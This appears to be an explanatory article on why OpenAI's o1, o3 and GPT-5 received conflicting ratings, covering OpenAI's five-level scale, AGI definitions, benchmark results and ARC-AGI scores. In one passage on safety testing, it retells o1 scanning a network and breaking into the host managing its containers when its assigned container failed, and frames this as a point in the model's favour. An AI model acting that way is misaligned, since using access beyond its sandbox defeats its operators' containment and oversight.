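# Why o1, o3 and GPT-5 received conflicting ratings

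## The three models and what was claimed about them

o1, o3 and GPT-5 are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, brought them out between September 2024 and August 2025. Over about thirteen months they collected ratings that are hard to reconcile. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, placed o1 at a level that the company describes as human-level problem solving. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on visual puzzles, wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 was not yet artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with the breadth of human ability. Four months later the economist Tyler Cowen judged that o3 was AGI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimated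 that o3 and GPT-5 succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person between one and a half hours and a little over two. And Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), put GPT-5 57% of the way to AGI.

### What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. o1, o3 and GPT-5 in its thinking mode are reasoning models. Earlier chat models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, start answering immediately and write the answer piece by piece. Axios drew this contrast in *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), which refers to o1 by its code name. Researchers had known since 2022 that an ordinary model often does better if the user asks it to work step by step. OpenAI trained o1 to work this way.

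The training has two stages. The model first learns from a large stock of text, like any language model. For o1, OpenAI (2024) lists web data, scientific literature, paywalled archives and its own datasets. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. OpenAI has not published its algorithm, but DeepSeek published one for its model R1-Zero, which Stanford (2026) teaches in a course on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Accuracy and response length rose together during training, although the algorithm does not directly reward length. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into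 easier ones and drop approaches that were failing.

Test-time compute is the computation a model spends on answering, as opposed to the computation spent on training it. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rises smoothly with both. A model can use more test-time compute by working through a longer chain of steps, or by answering the same question many times and having some rule pick one of the answers. The AIME is a fifteen-question mathematics exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function chose among 1,000. o1's score on the same problems therefore varied by nineteen points depending on how many answers it gave and how one was chosen.

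Picking the most common answer from multiple samples predates o1. The Stanford slides show that it raised the score of Minerva, an older model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, with gains stopping well before 100 samples. The new gain with o1 came from a longer chain of thought within a single attempt.

OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school-age programmers. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile of contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. A reasoning model's score therefore means little without knowing how much computation went into the answers. OpenAI ran most of the tests in its o1 announcement at the maximum computation setting.

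It is less clear how o3 turns extra computation into better answers. ARC Prize suggested, in what it called speculation, that o3 searches through many possible chains of steps, guided by an evaluator model. OpenAI did have a tool of this sort, the scoring function it used for o1's 93%, but that does not show that o3 works this way.

### o1, o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, but most of the headline figures in the announcement were for the unreleased o1. With one attempt per problem, o1-preview solved 45% of the AIME maths problems and o1 solved 74%. On the programming site Codeforces, o1-preview ranked at the 62nd percentile of competitors and o1 at the 89th. People who tried o1-preview that autumn were therefore using a weaker model than the one they had read about. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. It also introduced a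 $200-a-month subscription that day, which included an exclusive version of the model (VentureBeat, 2024).

OpenAI has used the name o3 for two different models. It presented a preview on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize published its test of that model the same day. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to ChatGPT's paying users and to developers, and confirmed to ARC Prize that this was not the version the foundation had tested. Here, "o3-preview" means the December 2024 version and "released o3" means the April 2025 version. Released o3 could search the web, run Python code and work on images while reasoning. OpenAI (2025) said it had increased both training compute and "inference-time reasoning" tenfold for this model, and that performance kept improving the longer the model ran.

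GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, is a system of several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions take over once users reach their usage limit. Paying users could also select the thinking mode. GPT-5 replaced both GPT-4o and o3 as the default in ChatGPT, so for many people it was the first reasoning model they used, often in its fast mode. OpenAI ran its published benchmarks at high reasoning effort, which it calls the upper bound of what a user might experience. A casual user's opinion of GPT-5 and its benchmark scores may therefore concern different models.

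### How people rate a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that is used to compare different systems. It becomes less useful as the systems improve. By September 2024, the best models did so well on two standard sets of mathematics problems that, according to OpenAI, the results no longer distinguished between them, so the company turned to the AIME.

A benchmark score becomes a claim about human level only when the model is compared with particular people. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI compared the model with high-school mathematicians on the AIME, competitive programmers on Codeforces, and experts with PhDs on GPQA diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. o1 beat the experts OpenAI had recruited for GPQA diamond, but OpenAI added that this did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that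 a PhD should be able to solve. The breakdown by subject supports this caution, since o1 answered 93% of the physics questions correctly in a single attempt but 65% of the chemistry questions.

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to a test, or material close to it, beforehand, so a good score may reflect memory rather than ability. OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. This is a mild case, because ARC Prize based its main result on 100 puzzles it keeps private. Practice on the same type of puzzle may still have helped, and ARC Prize had no version of the model without that practice for comparison. A model that can browse the web may also find the answers during the test. OpenAI found that this happened with the released o3 and with o4-mini, a smaller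 model launched alongside it. The company blocked some websites, had another model check every attempt for copied solutions, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong.

A level scheme sorts AI systems into ordered levels, much as the car industry grades self-driving vehicles. OpenAI's has five, which Axios listed in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Google DeepMind researchers had published a different scheme in 2023, which runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". Unlike a benchmark, which gives a number, a level scheme gives a category, and someone has to decide what evidence is enough for the next level. Axios doubted that OpenAI's scheme was progress, since "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI itself.

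### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The nearest thing to a test of this in the GPT-5 announcement is an internal benchmark of knowledge work in more than 40 occupations, on which GPT-5 was "comparable to or better than experts in roughly half the cases". On those figures GPT-5 does not meet the charter's definition, because the result covers only about half the cases and includes those where GPT-5 merely matched the experts. The benchmark also gives little evidence of autonomy, since it consists of separate tasks.

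Other definitions use different criteria. METR describes AGI as matching or exceeding people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, while noting that definitions vary. It also quotes a 1997 definition that required systems usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. ARC Prize, which builds its tests from tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, says AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise such tasks any longer. According to The Decoder, which relayed a report by The Information, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest partner, added to the charter's wording a condition that the systems generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors.

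The term AGI also mattered financially to OpenAI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that under the company's rules at the time, its board decided when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI. She also noticed that OpenAI's five-level scale does not use the term, so even a system at the top level would leave it formally open whether OpenAI had attained AGI.

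### The verdicts

Here, a verdict is a published judgement that places a model on a scale or states whether it is AGI. Altman gave his first verdict on o1 at a T-Mobile event, where Axios heard it. He gave his second at OpenAI's developer conference, and a commentator's video, *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* (2024), includes the recording. METR's scale is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Hendrycks and colleagues use an AGI Score from 0 to 100%, which adds up scores for ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. ARC-AGI-2 is a later set of ARC Prize's puzzles that is harder for AI than ARC-AGI-1.

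| Date | Model | Who judged | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 September 2024 | o1, then available as o1-preview | Sam Altman | At the beginning of level 2 of 5 ("reasoners") |
| 1 October 2024 | o1, then available as o1-preview | Sam Altman | "Clearly" at level 2; not AGI-like "in a few important ways" |
| 20 December 2024 | o3-preview | ARC Prize | 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5% with about 172 times the compute; not AGI yet |
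| March 2025 | o1 | METR | 50% time horizon of about 40 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | METR | 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half |
| April 2025 | Released o3 | Tyler Cowen | AGI |
| April 2025 | Released o3 | ARC Prize | About 3% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 in thinking mode | METR | 50% time horizon of a little over two hours |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | Hendrycks and colleagues | AGI Score of 57% |

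Newer models have since overtaken all three. OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT and is retiring it for developers. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a study of business customers, tracks the arrival of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 between April and September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which took its dates from company announcements.

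The scores in the table are now historical, but people still judge newer models with the same kinds of test and the same disputed word. Each verdict depends on a criterion that specifies which tasks count, which people serve as the comparison, how the results combine, and where the pass mark lies. To explain the conflicting ratings, we need to identify which parts of each criterion led to its verdict.

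## OpenAI's claim that o1 is a "Reasoner"

OpenAI presented a five-level scale of AI progress to its employees on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg reported it two days later, in an article that NDTV also published as *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*. In September Altman used the scale to rate o1, which was the first rating of any of the three models.

### The five levels

Bloomberg's article reproduced an OpenAI document with a name and a one-line definition for each level, and described some of the levels in more detail.

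| Level | Name | OpenAI's one-line definition | Bloomberg's fuller description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
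| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The most advanced level |

According to Bloomberg, executives and other senior leaders at OpenAI drew up the levels, which they considered a work in progress, and planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board. On 23 July the company posted on X that it was developing levels to "categorize and track AI progress" and would share more soon (Fanatical Futurist, 2024).

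Level 2 has two wordings, which set different standards. "Human-level problem solving" is vague. Bloomberg's version is more exact, defining a Reasoner as an AI that can handle "basic problem-solving tasks" at the level of someone who holds a doctorate but has no tools to work with. The restriction on tools applies only to the human, which makes the standard easier to meet, since a chemist at work looks things up and runs software. Bloomberg's wording sets no limit on how much computation the AI may use, and it leaves unclear which tasks are basic and whether the doctorate has to be in the subject of the question.

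OpenAI's executives told employees at a meeting that the company was at level 1 but "on the cusp" of level 2, and demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that OpenAI thought the project showed new skills that rose to human-like reasoning. Bloomberg did not identify the project, so it is unclear whether it was an early form of o1, which came out about nine weeks later. Either way, OpenAI's leaders already had a candidate for level 2 when they introduced the scale.

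### Altman's two ratings of o1

Altman first rated o1 on 18 September 2024, six days after OpenAI released o1-preview. He was speaking at T-Mobile's capital markets day, an event for investors, where he was promoting OpenAI's new partnership with the company. The deal gave T-Mobile access to the o1 models for a customer-service system (Fortune, 2024).

According to Axios' *OpenAI's latest model is just getting started* (2024), Altman said that o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from level 1 to the beginning of level 2. He compared o1 with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and expected improvements on the scale of those between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He said that the move from level 1 to level 2 had taken a while, but that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly".

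"The beginning of level 2" is a reporter's paraphrase, and other accounts of the same talk differ. McKay (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, listed chatbots as the current state and Reasoners as "emerging with O1". AINews' *OpenAI's o1 Model* says of level 2 only that o1 "is at this stage".

Altman made the stronger claim himself at OpenAI's developer conference on 1 October, according to the transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024). Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, asked him how close the company was to AGI. Altman answered that it had become harder to say why a system was not AGI, and that the word was so overloaded that OpenAI was trying to stop using it and had adopted levels. He named the five levels, adding "like, roughly", and said that with o1 "we clearly got to level two". As evidence he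 mentioned "really quite impressive Python tasks" and called o1 a very smart model.

OpenAI released no newer reasoning model in the thirteen days between the two events, and Altman cited no new test. Perhaps his opinion of o1 had risen, or Axios had made his first statement sound more cautious than it was. Nobody outside the company could check either rating against a pass mark, because OpenAI had not published one.

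### The results OpenAI published with o1

The announcement of 12 September claims that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. This is close to the language of level 2, though the announcement does not mention the five levels. These are the main results that OpenAI compared with people, along with its breakdown of GPQA by subject. The GPQA and AIME scores are for a single attempt per question.

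| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA diamond, all subjects | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | Experts with PhDs: just under 70% |
| GPQA diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | None given |
| GPQA diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | None given |
| GPQA diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | None given |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | None given for a single attempt |
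| Codeforces, percentile | 11th | 62nd | 89th | People who compete on the site |

The AIME result has the most flattering human comparison and the least relevant one. OpenAI's opening summary places o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. That ranking goes with o1's best score, 13.9 out of 15, which took 1,000 answers to each problem. OpenAI did not give a national ranking for the 11.1 that o1 averaged with one answer per problem. The students were also in high school, so a place among them cannot show that a model is level with people who have doctorates. (The post is not consistent about the older model either: GPT-4o solves 12% of the problems in the main text, and in the appendix 9.3% with one attempt or 13.4% by majority vote.)

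OpenAI tested o1's programming in simulated Codeforces contests, with rules close to the real ones and ten submissions allowed. o1 earned a rating of 1,673 on Elo, a system borrowed from chess that rates players by their results against other rated players. The comparison is again with human competitors who have all kinds of education. OpenAI also reported that o1 scored 78.2% on MMMU, a test with questions about images, and called the model "competitive with human experts", but the text gives no score for those experts.

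GPQA is therefore the only test in the announcement with a published score for the kind of person level 2 requires. The announcement omits the score of the PhDs OpenAI recruited, but Nature reported the company's figure, just under 70%, in a passage that Human Progress reprinted. A later OpenAI page on science benchmarks uses a rounded 70% as the expert baseline. The announcement does not state how many experts there were, how long they had, whether they could use tools, or whether physicists answered only physics questions. The last omission matters a great deal because if chemists, for example, answered questions on quantum mechanics, the average could fall well below what specialists score in their own fields.

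o1 beat the experts by seven or eight points. o1-preview, the version on sale when Altman gave both his ratings, beat them by three or four. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, the preview's score rose to 78.3%, slightly above the 78.0% that o1 got in the same way. On science questions, then, it makes little difference whether Altman meant the preview or the unreleased model. On the AIME it makes a difference of thirty points.

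In chemistry and biology, o1 scored below the experts' average for the whole test. It may still have matched chemists at chemistry, because the chemistry questions may be harder for people too. GPT-4o also did worst on them. The announcement doesn't give expert scores for each subject, so we can't tell whether o1 matched people with doctorates in their own fields.

Besides exam results, OpenAI published a comparison in which its human trainers saw anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended prompts and chose which they preferred. The trainers strongly favoured o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics. They did not prefer it on some tasks involving ordinary language, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "not well-suited for all use cases".

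### From the results to level 2

Whether these results put o1 at level 2 depends on what "basic problem-solving" means. If it means answering exam questions, Altman has a good case. GPT-4o scored about 51% on GPQA diamond, far below the experts, and o1-preview scored 73%, a little above them. OpenAI put itself at level 1 in July, when GPT-4o was its newest model, and at level 2 after o1-preview came out. Using the experts' GPQA score as the pass mark for level 2 would give the same two ratings.

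But this is a reconstruction. Altman never named GPQA as the test for level 2, and the only kind of evidence he mentioned in October was Python programming. The word "basic" also fits the test badly, since the diamond questions are the hardest in the set. The experts got about 30% of the answers wrong, so a model can match them with the same error rate. It can reach that average with excellent scores in physics and mediocre ones in chemistry.

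If "basic problem-solving" means solving any new problem that an educated person could work out unaided, there is less evidence, and it is more mixed. OpenAI's exam results don't settle this, because exam questions come in familiar forms that the model may have practised. Some of the better evidence came from people who wrote their own problems. *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that it was "surprisingly difficult" to write puzzles that o1 could not solve. For example, o1 correctly answered that 20 pairs of six-sided dice cannot add up to 250 (the maximum is 240) and that a car full of helium will not float away. The article rated o1 clearly ahead of every other language model then available, but it also described a few puzzles that o1 failed.

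An episode from OpenAI's safety testing, which Axios retold, also counts in o1's favour. Testers asked o1 to break into a program running in a container, a sealed-off software environment. The container failed to start, which nobody had planned, so o1 scanned the network, found a way into the machine that managed the containers, and used that access to get the target information. But this is a single incident in a field where o1 was strong, and it doesn't show how often the model would cope with unexpected obstacles in other fields.

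Failures on simple puzzles matter because the human standard depends on the task. People with doctorates miss nearly a third of the GPQA diamond questions, so a model can make many mistakes there and still match them. The same people miss very few easy puzzles, so a model that solves most of them but fails a handful does worse than they do. ARC-AGI-1 tests this systematically with coloured-grid puzzles, and o1 scored far lower on them than o3-preview did three months later. On the broad reading, o1 had not clearly reached level 2 by October 2024.

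OpenAI could have settled the question by saying which tasks it had in mind. The company wrote the scale, built the model, picked the tests, recruited the human experts and announced the result, and no outside body took part in the rating. Goldman suspected a commercial motive as early as July, because being on the verge of level 2 showed that OpenAI was not lagging behind, without suggesting that it had leapt ahead. Her suspicion doesn't show that the rating was wrong, but it is a reason to want a test that someone else could run, especially since Altman gave his ratings to a partner's investors and to developers who were paying to build on OpenAI's models.

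### Objections to the scale itself

Even with a fair test for level 2, the scale is flawed because its levels are different activities, which a system may not master in order. Many people can work independently for days, as level 3 requires, without being able to solve problems like someone with a doctorate. Most grocery shops and taxi companies, which are organisations, run without inventors. An AI system might therefore manage the routine work of a small company, which sounds like level 5, while failing at levels 2 and 4.

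Google DeepMind's scheme avoids this because all its levels are based on how well a system performs compared with people. Goldman noted that in 2023 DeepMind's researchers rated the chatbots of the time "emerging" and said no system had yet gone beyond that level.

OpenAI's leaders gave a reason for the order of the levels. Altman said that level 2 makes level 3 possible, and Weil explained at the developer conference that a model that reasons can break a hard problem into simpler ones and act on them. This is a plausible account of how OpenAI expected to build agents, but it makes the scale a list of stages in the company's own plans, and a system's place on that list does not measure how its general ability compares with a person's. o1 also shows how far apart two neighbouring stages can be. Bloomberg described level 3 systems as acting for several days, whereas METR later put o1's 50%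 time horizon at about 40 minutes. The first figure is how long the machine works and the second is how long a person would need, but the gap is large even allowing for that difference.

The upper levels also describe more than human-level ability. A level 5 system could do the work of a whole organisation, which no single person can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a system as superintelligent if it far outperforms the best human minds in many general fields, whether through speed, better thinking, or combining many smaller intelligences. A level 5 system could well qualify in the last way. Even a level 2 system would have some advantages over the people it supposedly equals, because it could answer questions in physics, chemistry and biology within minutes, while a person usually has a doctorate in only one of them. OpenAI's one-line definitions do not make clear whether level 5 means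 only matching human organisations.

Readers also disagreed on how the levels related to AGI. Axios presented them as five levels *of* AGI, while Bloomberg treated them as steps toward it. Goldman asked whether AGI was level 4, level 5 or a future level 6. Altman's remarks fit Bloomberg's reading best. In October he said that most people would probably not call a level 3 system AGI, although some might, and that speeding up scientific discovery, roughly level 4, was for him a very important part of having AGI.

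The names of the levels add to the confusion because they suggest more than the definitions require. "Innovators" suggests a machine that invents things, but the one-line definition covers any AI that can "aid in invention". In November 2025 OpenAI published early evidence that GPT-5 can speed up scientific work, in some cases cutting days or weeks to hours. That might already put GPT-5 at level 4 under the one-line definition, but Bloomberg's wording requires the AI itself to come up with innovations, so saving scientists time would not be enough. "Human-level problem solving" has the same weakness. It leaves out the doctorate, the lack of tools and the word "basic", yet it is the version people repeated about o1.

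The best defence of the scale is that OpenAI used it as a rough internal marker and never offered it as a measurement. The company called it unfinished, and Altman added "roughly" when he listed the levels in public. He also told the developers that progress would be a smooth exponential, and that most people would probably not agree in hindsight on when AI had reached AGI. If "level 2" is shorthand for a new kind of model that does what GPT-4o could not, it suits o1 well, because o1's gains over GPT-4o on the AIME and GPQA diamond are hard to describe as incremental.

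This defence works for a slide at a staff meeting, but less well for the claim "we clearly got to level two". Level 2 is defined by comparison with people who hold doctorates, so listeners can reasonably ask for the result. OpenAI had made that comparison on one science test. It also had strong results in mathematics and code, but little that compared o1 with highly educated people on other kinds of problem-solving.

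OpenAI may never have given o3 or GPT-5 a level. It opened its GPT-5 announcement by promising "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", but that phrase does not correspond to any of the five levels.

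## o3 on the ARC-AGI tests: 87.5% on the first version, about 3% on the second

OpenAI rated o1 on its own scale, citing tests it had chosen, but the first assessment of o3 came from an outside organization, ARC Prize. It wrote the puzzles, kept the solutions private and published the scores on 20 December 2024, while OpenAI supplied the model and decided how much computation it would use. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the puzzles in 2019 and co-founded ARC Prize in 2024, wrote the assessment. He called o3-preview a genuine breakthrough but did not think it was AGI.

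*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates Chollet's own definition of AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve new problems that nobody designed or trained it for. Under this definition, deep knowledge of chemistry isn't a sign of AGI, because a system can get it from training. Solving puzzles with a million guesses isn't a sign of AGI either, because guessing is inefficient.

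### What an ARC-AGI puzzle looks like

In an ARC-AGI task, the solver sees a few example pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to construct the output. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks rest on a single simple idea. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give "objects fall down" as an example. A small task with that rule could go like this, on grids four cells wide and four high that are mostly black:

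- A red cell at the top of the second column moves to the bottom of that column.
- A blue cell halfway down the fourth column moves to the bottom of that column.
- A green cell is at the top of the first column and a grey cell at the bottom. In the output the grey cell has not moved, and the green cell sits directly on top of it.

The red and blue examples fit the rule "move every coloured cell to the bottom row", but the green example rules it out, because the green cell stops when it reaches the grey one. If the test input has a yellow cell at the top of the third column and an orange cell just below it, the orange cell should end up in the bottom row with the yellow cell on top of it. None of the examples shows two cells falling together, but a person who sees the cells as falling objects will still get it right.

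The solver needs no language and no facts about the world. Chollet assumes only what he calls Core Knowledge, such as objects, counting and basic geometry, which children typically have before the age of four. Every task follows a different rule, so knowing the answer to one should not help with another. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later test in the series. The GPQA questions on which OpenAI compared o1 with PhDs are nearly the opposite, since they take years of study even to understand.

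### The semi-private set, the 85% mark and the $10,000 limit

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and two hidden sets of 100 tasks each, one private and one semi-private. ARC Prize uses the private set for its annual contest, in which entrants' programs run offline. Models like o3 run on their maker's servers, so testing them requires sending the tasks over the internet. The essay *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that the organisers did not want to send the private tasks to companies that might train on them. In mid-2024 they therefore added the semi-private set, which they use only to test such systems. ARC Prize now requires the companies not to keep the data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time.

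Scores on the public evaluation tasks are harder to trust. Their solutions are on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and many language models have trained on GitHub data. The tasks also seem to be easier. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that Icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but 17% of the semi-private ones. Icecuber contains no language model that could have read the solutions, so leakage cannot explain the whole difference.

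The 85% mark is the threshold for ARC Prize's Grand Prize, $700,000 in 2025. To win, a program must solve at least 85% of the private set without internet access and within a tight budget, and its creators must publish their code, so a model on OpenAI's servers cannot enter. o3-preview scored 87.5%, but on the semi-private set and with no effective budget limit. The 85% mark was never a threshold for AGI either. Chollet wrote in his December verdict that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI".

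Commercial models compete on a separate leaderboard, where a full run may cost at most $10,000, so only o3-preview's scores from runs within that limit counted. ARC Prize set the limit because a program with unlimited computation could solve the puzzles by trying huge numbers of simple rules.

### The December 2024 test

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3-preview with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024. A sample is one complete attempt at an answer. The table shows the results on the 100 semi-private tasks, next to ARC Prize's earlier scores for GPT-4o and o1. The o1 figures come from ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). A token is a word or part of a word.

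| System | Score on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set | Tokens per task | Estimated cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5% | not given | not given |
| o1-preview | 18% | not given | not given |
| o1, low effort | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium effort | 31% | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high effort | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 | $26 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million | $4,560 |

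Both o3-preview runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run's extra computation went into more attempts of about the same length. The larger run used roughly 170 times as much computation as the smaller one and scored about twelve points higher. The smaller run still used fifteen times as many tokens per task as o1 at high effort.

The dollar figures are much less solid, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview and it never had a price. In January 2025 ARC Prize put the cost at about $20 per task for the small run and $3,400 for the large one. Chollet and colleagues later gave $200 and $20,000. The page now uses $80 per million tokens, the price of o3-pro, a costlier version of o3 that came out later, and arrives at the numbers in the table. (One row does not fit even that price. The page has $66,772 for the run on the 400 public tasks with 6 samples, but 111 million tokens at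 $80 per million come to about $8,900, and ARC Prize originally put that run at $6,677.)

By the current estimate, the small run cost $2,680, so its 75.7% score qualified for the leaderboard, while the large run cost $456,000 and did not qualify. At $200 per task, the small run would have cost $20,000 and exceeded the limit too. Under either estimate, o3-preview cost more than the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

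OpenAI broke no rule by training o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 tasks. ARC Prize publishes those tasks so that people and programs can learn the format and the Core Knowledge ideas. But o3-preview had seen far more examples than a person taking the test for the first time. In April 2025 ARC Prize described the training data more loosely, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that included public evaluation tasks, the public scores of 82.8% and 91.5% would be weak evidence of its ability to solve new tasks. The semi-private scores would not be directly affected, because OpenAI did not have that set to train on.

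o1-preview scored about the same as an ordinary chat model on ARC-AGI, although Altman had placed o1 at "human-level problem solving". In September 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported scores on the public evaluation set of 21.2% for o1-preview and 21% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1-preview took more than ten times as long. ARC Prize's explanation was that o1 had gone from memorising answers to memorising patterns of reasoning. That would help on exams, where familiar patterns recur, but much less on puzzles whose rules are new each time.

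o3-preview's lead was smaller over systems that people had built specially for these puzzles. Two days before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a record of 53.6% on the semi-private set. Jeremy Berman, an entrepreneur, had reached it by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 small programs per task, keeping those that best reproduced the worked examples and asking for variations on them. The same model without this machinery scored 14%. And a combination of many cheap contest entries could solve 81% of the private set, according to Chollet, who concluded that ARC-AGI-1 was close to its ceiling.

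### How people do on ARC-AGI-1

Whether o3-preview reached human level on ARC-AGI-1 depends on which people took the test, and on which tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an independent study of 1,729 crowd-workers, who averaged 76% on the public training set and 64% on the harder public evaluation set. o3-preview beat the average crowd-worker on that evaluation set, scoring 82.8% with 6 samples and 91.5% with 1,024.

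However, the solutions to these tasks are on the internet. The model's scores on the hidden tasks are more trustworthy, but there is no good human average to compare them with. Two people tried the private set when it was new, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. Chollet and colleagues write that o3-preview passed "the nominal human baseline", but in the same paper they list the lack of an official human baseline among the flaws of ARC-AGI-1.

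o3-preview was probably better than an average paid volunteer, then, and worse than a capable person who takes care. Chollet and colleagues estimate that very intelligent people would get more than 97% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks right with little effort. The crowd-workers did very well as a group: ten people tried each public evaluation task, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases. o3-preview left about 9% of the same tasks unsolved even with 1,024 samples.

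### Why Chollet called o3 a breakthrough

Chollet sees ordinary language models as stores of millions of small programs picked up from human text. A prompt makes the model fetch a matching program and run it. This can produce any level of skill on familiar tasks, but it fails when the model has no stored program for the task. Solving a new task takes both knowledge, which language models have in abundance, and the ability to recombine pieces of it into a new program on the spot. Chollet thought the GPT models lacked this ability and o3 had it.

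The history of the benchmark supports him. Developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, but the GPT models' scores rose only from 0% to 5%. Heavy sampling helped an ordinary model to a limited extent. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 2,000 programs for each task and checked them against the worked examples. He got 43% on the semi-private set, well below o3-preview's score with 6 samples. This is good evidence that o3-preview did better because it was a different model, and not only because more money was spent on running it.

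Crude search does not explain o3-preview's scores, though many of the puzzles may be easier for computers than they look. Chollet and colleagues report that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one entry in the 2020 contest, mostly by programs that tried enormous numbers of simple rules. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these puzzles, most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two steps of reasoning. If the semi-private set has the same share of tasks that the 2020 entries could solve, and o3-preview solved all of them, it would still have needed about half of the remaining tasks to reach 75.7% and about three quarters of them to reach 87.5%.

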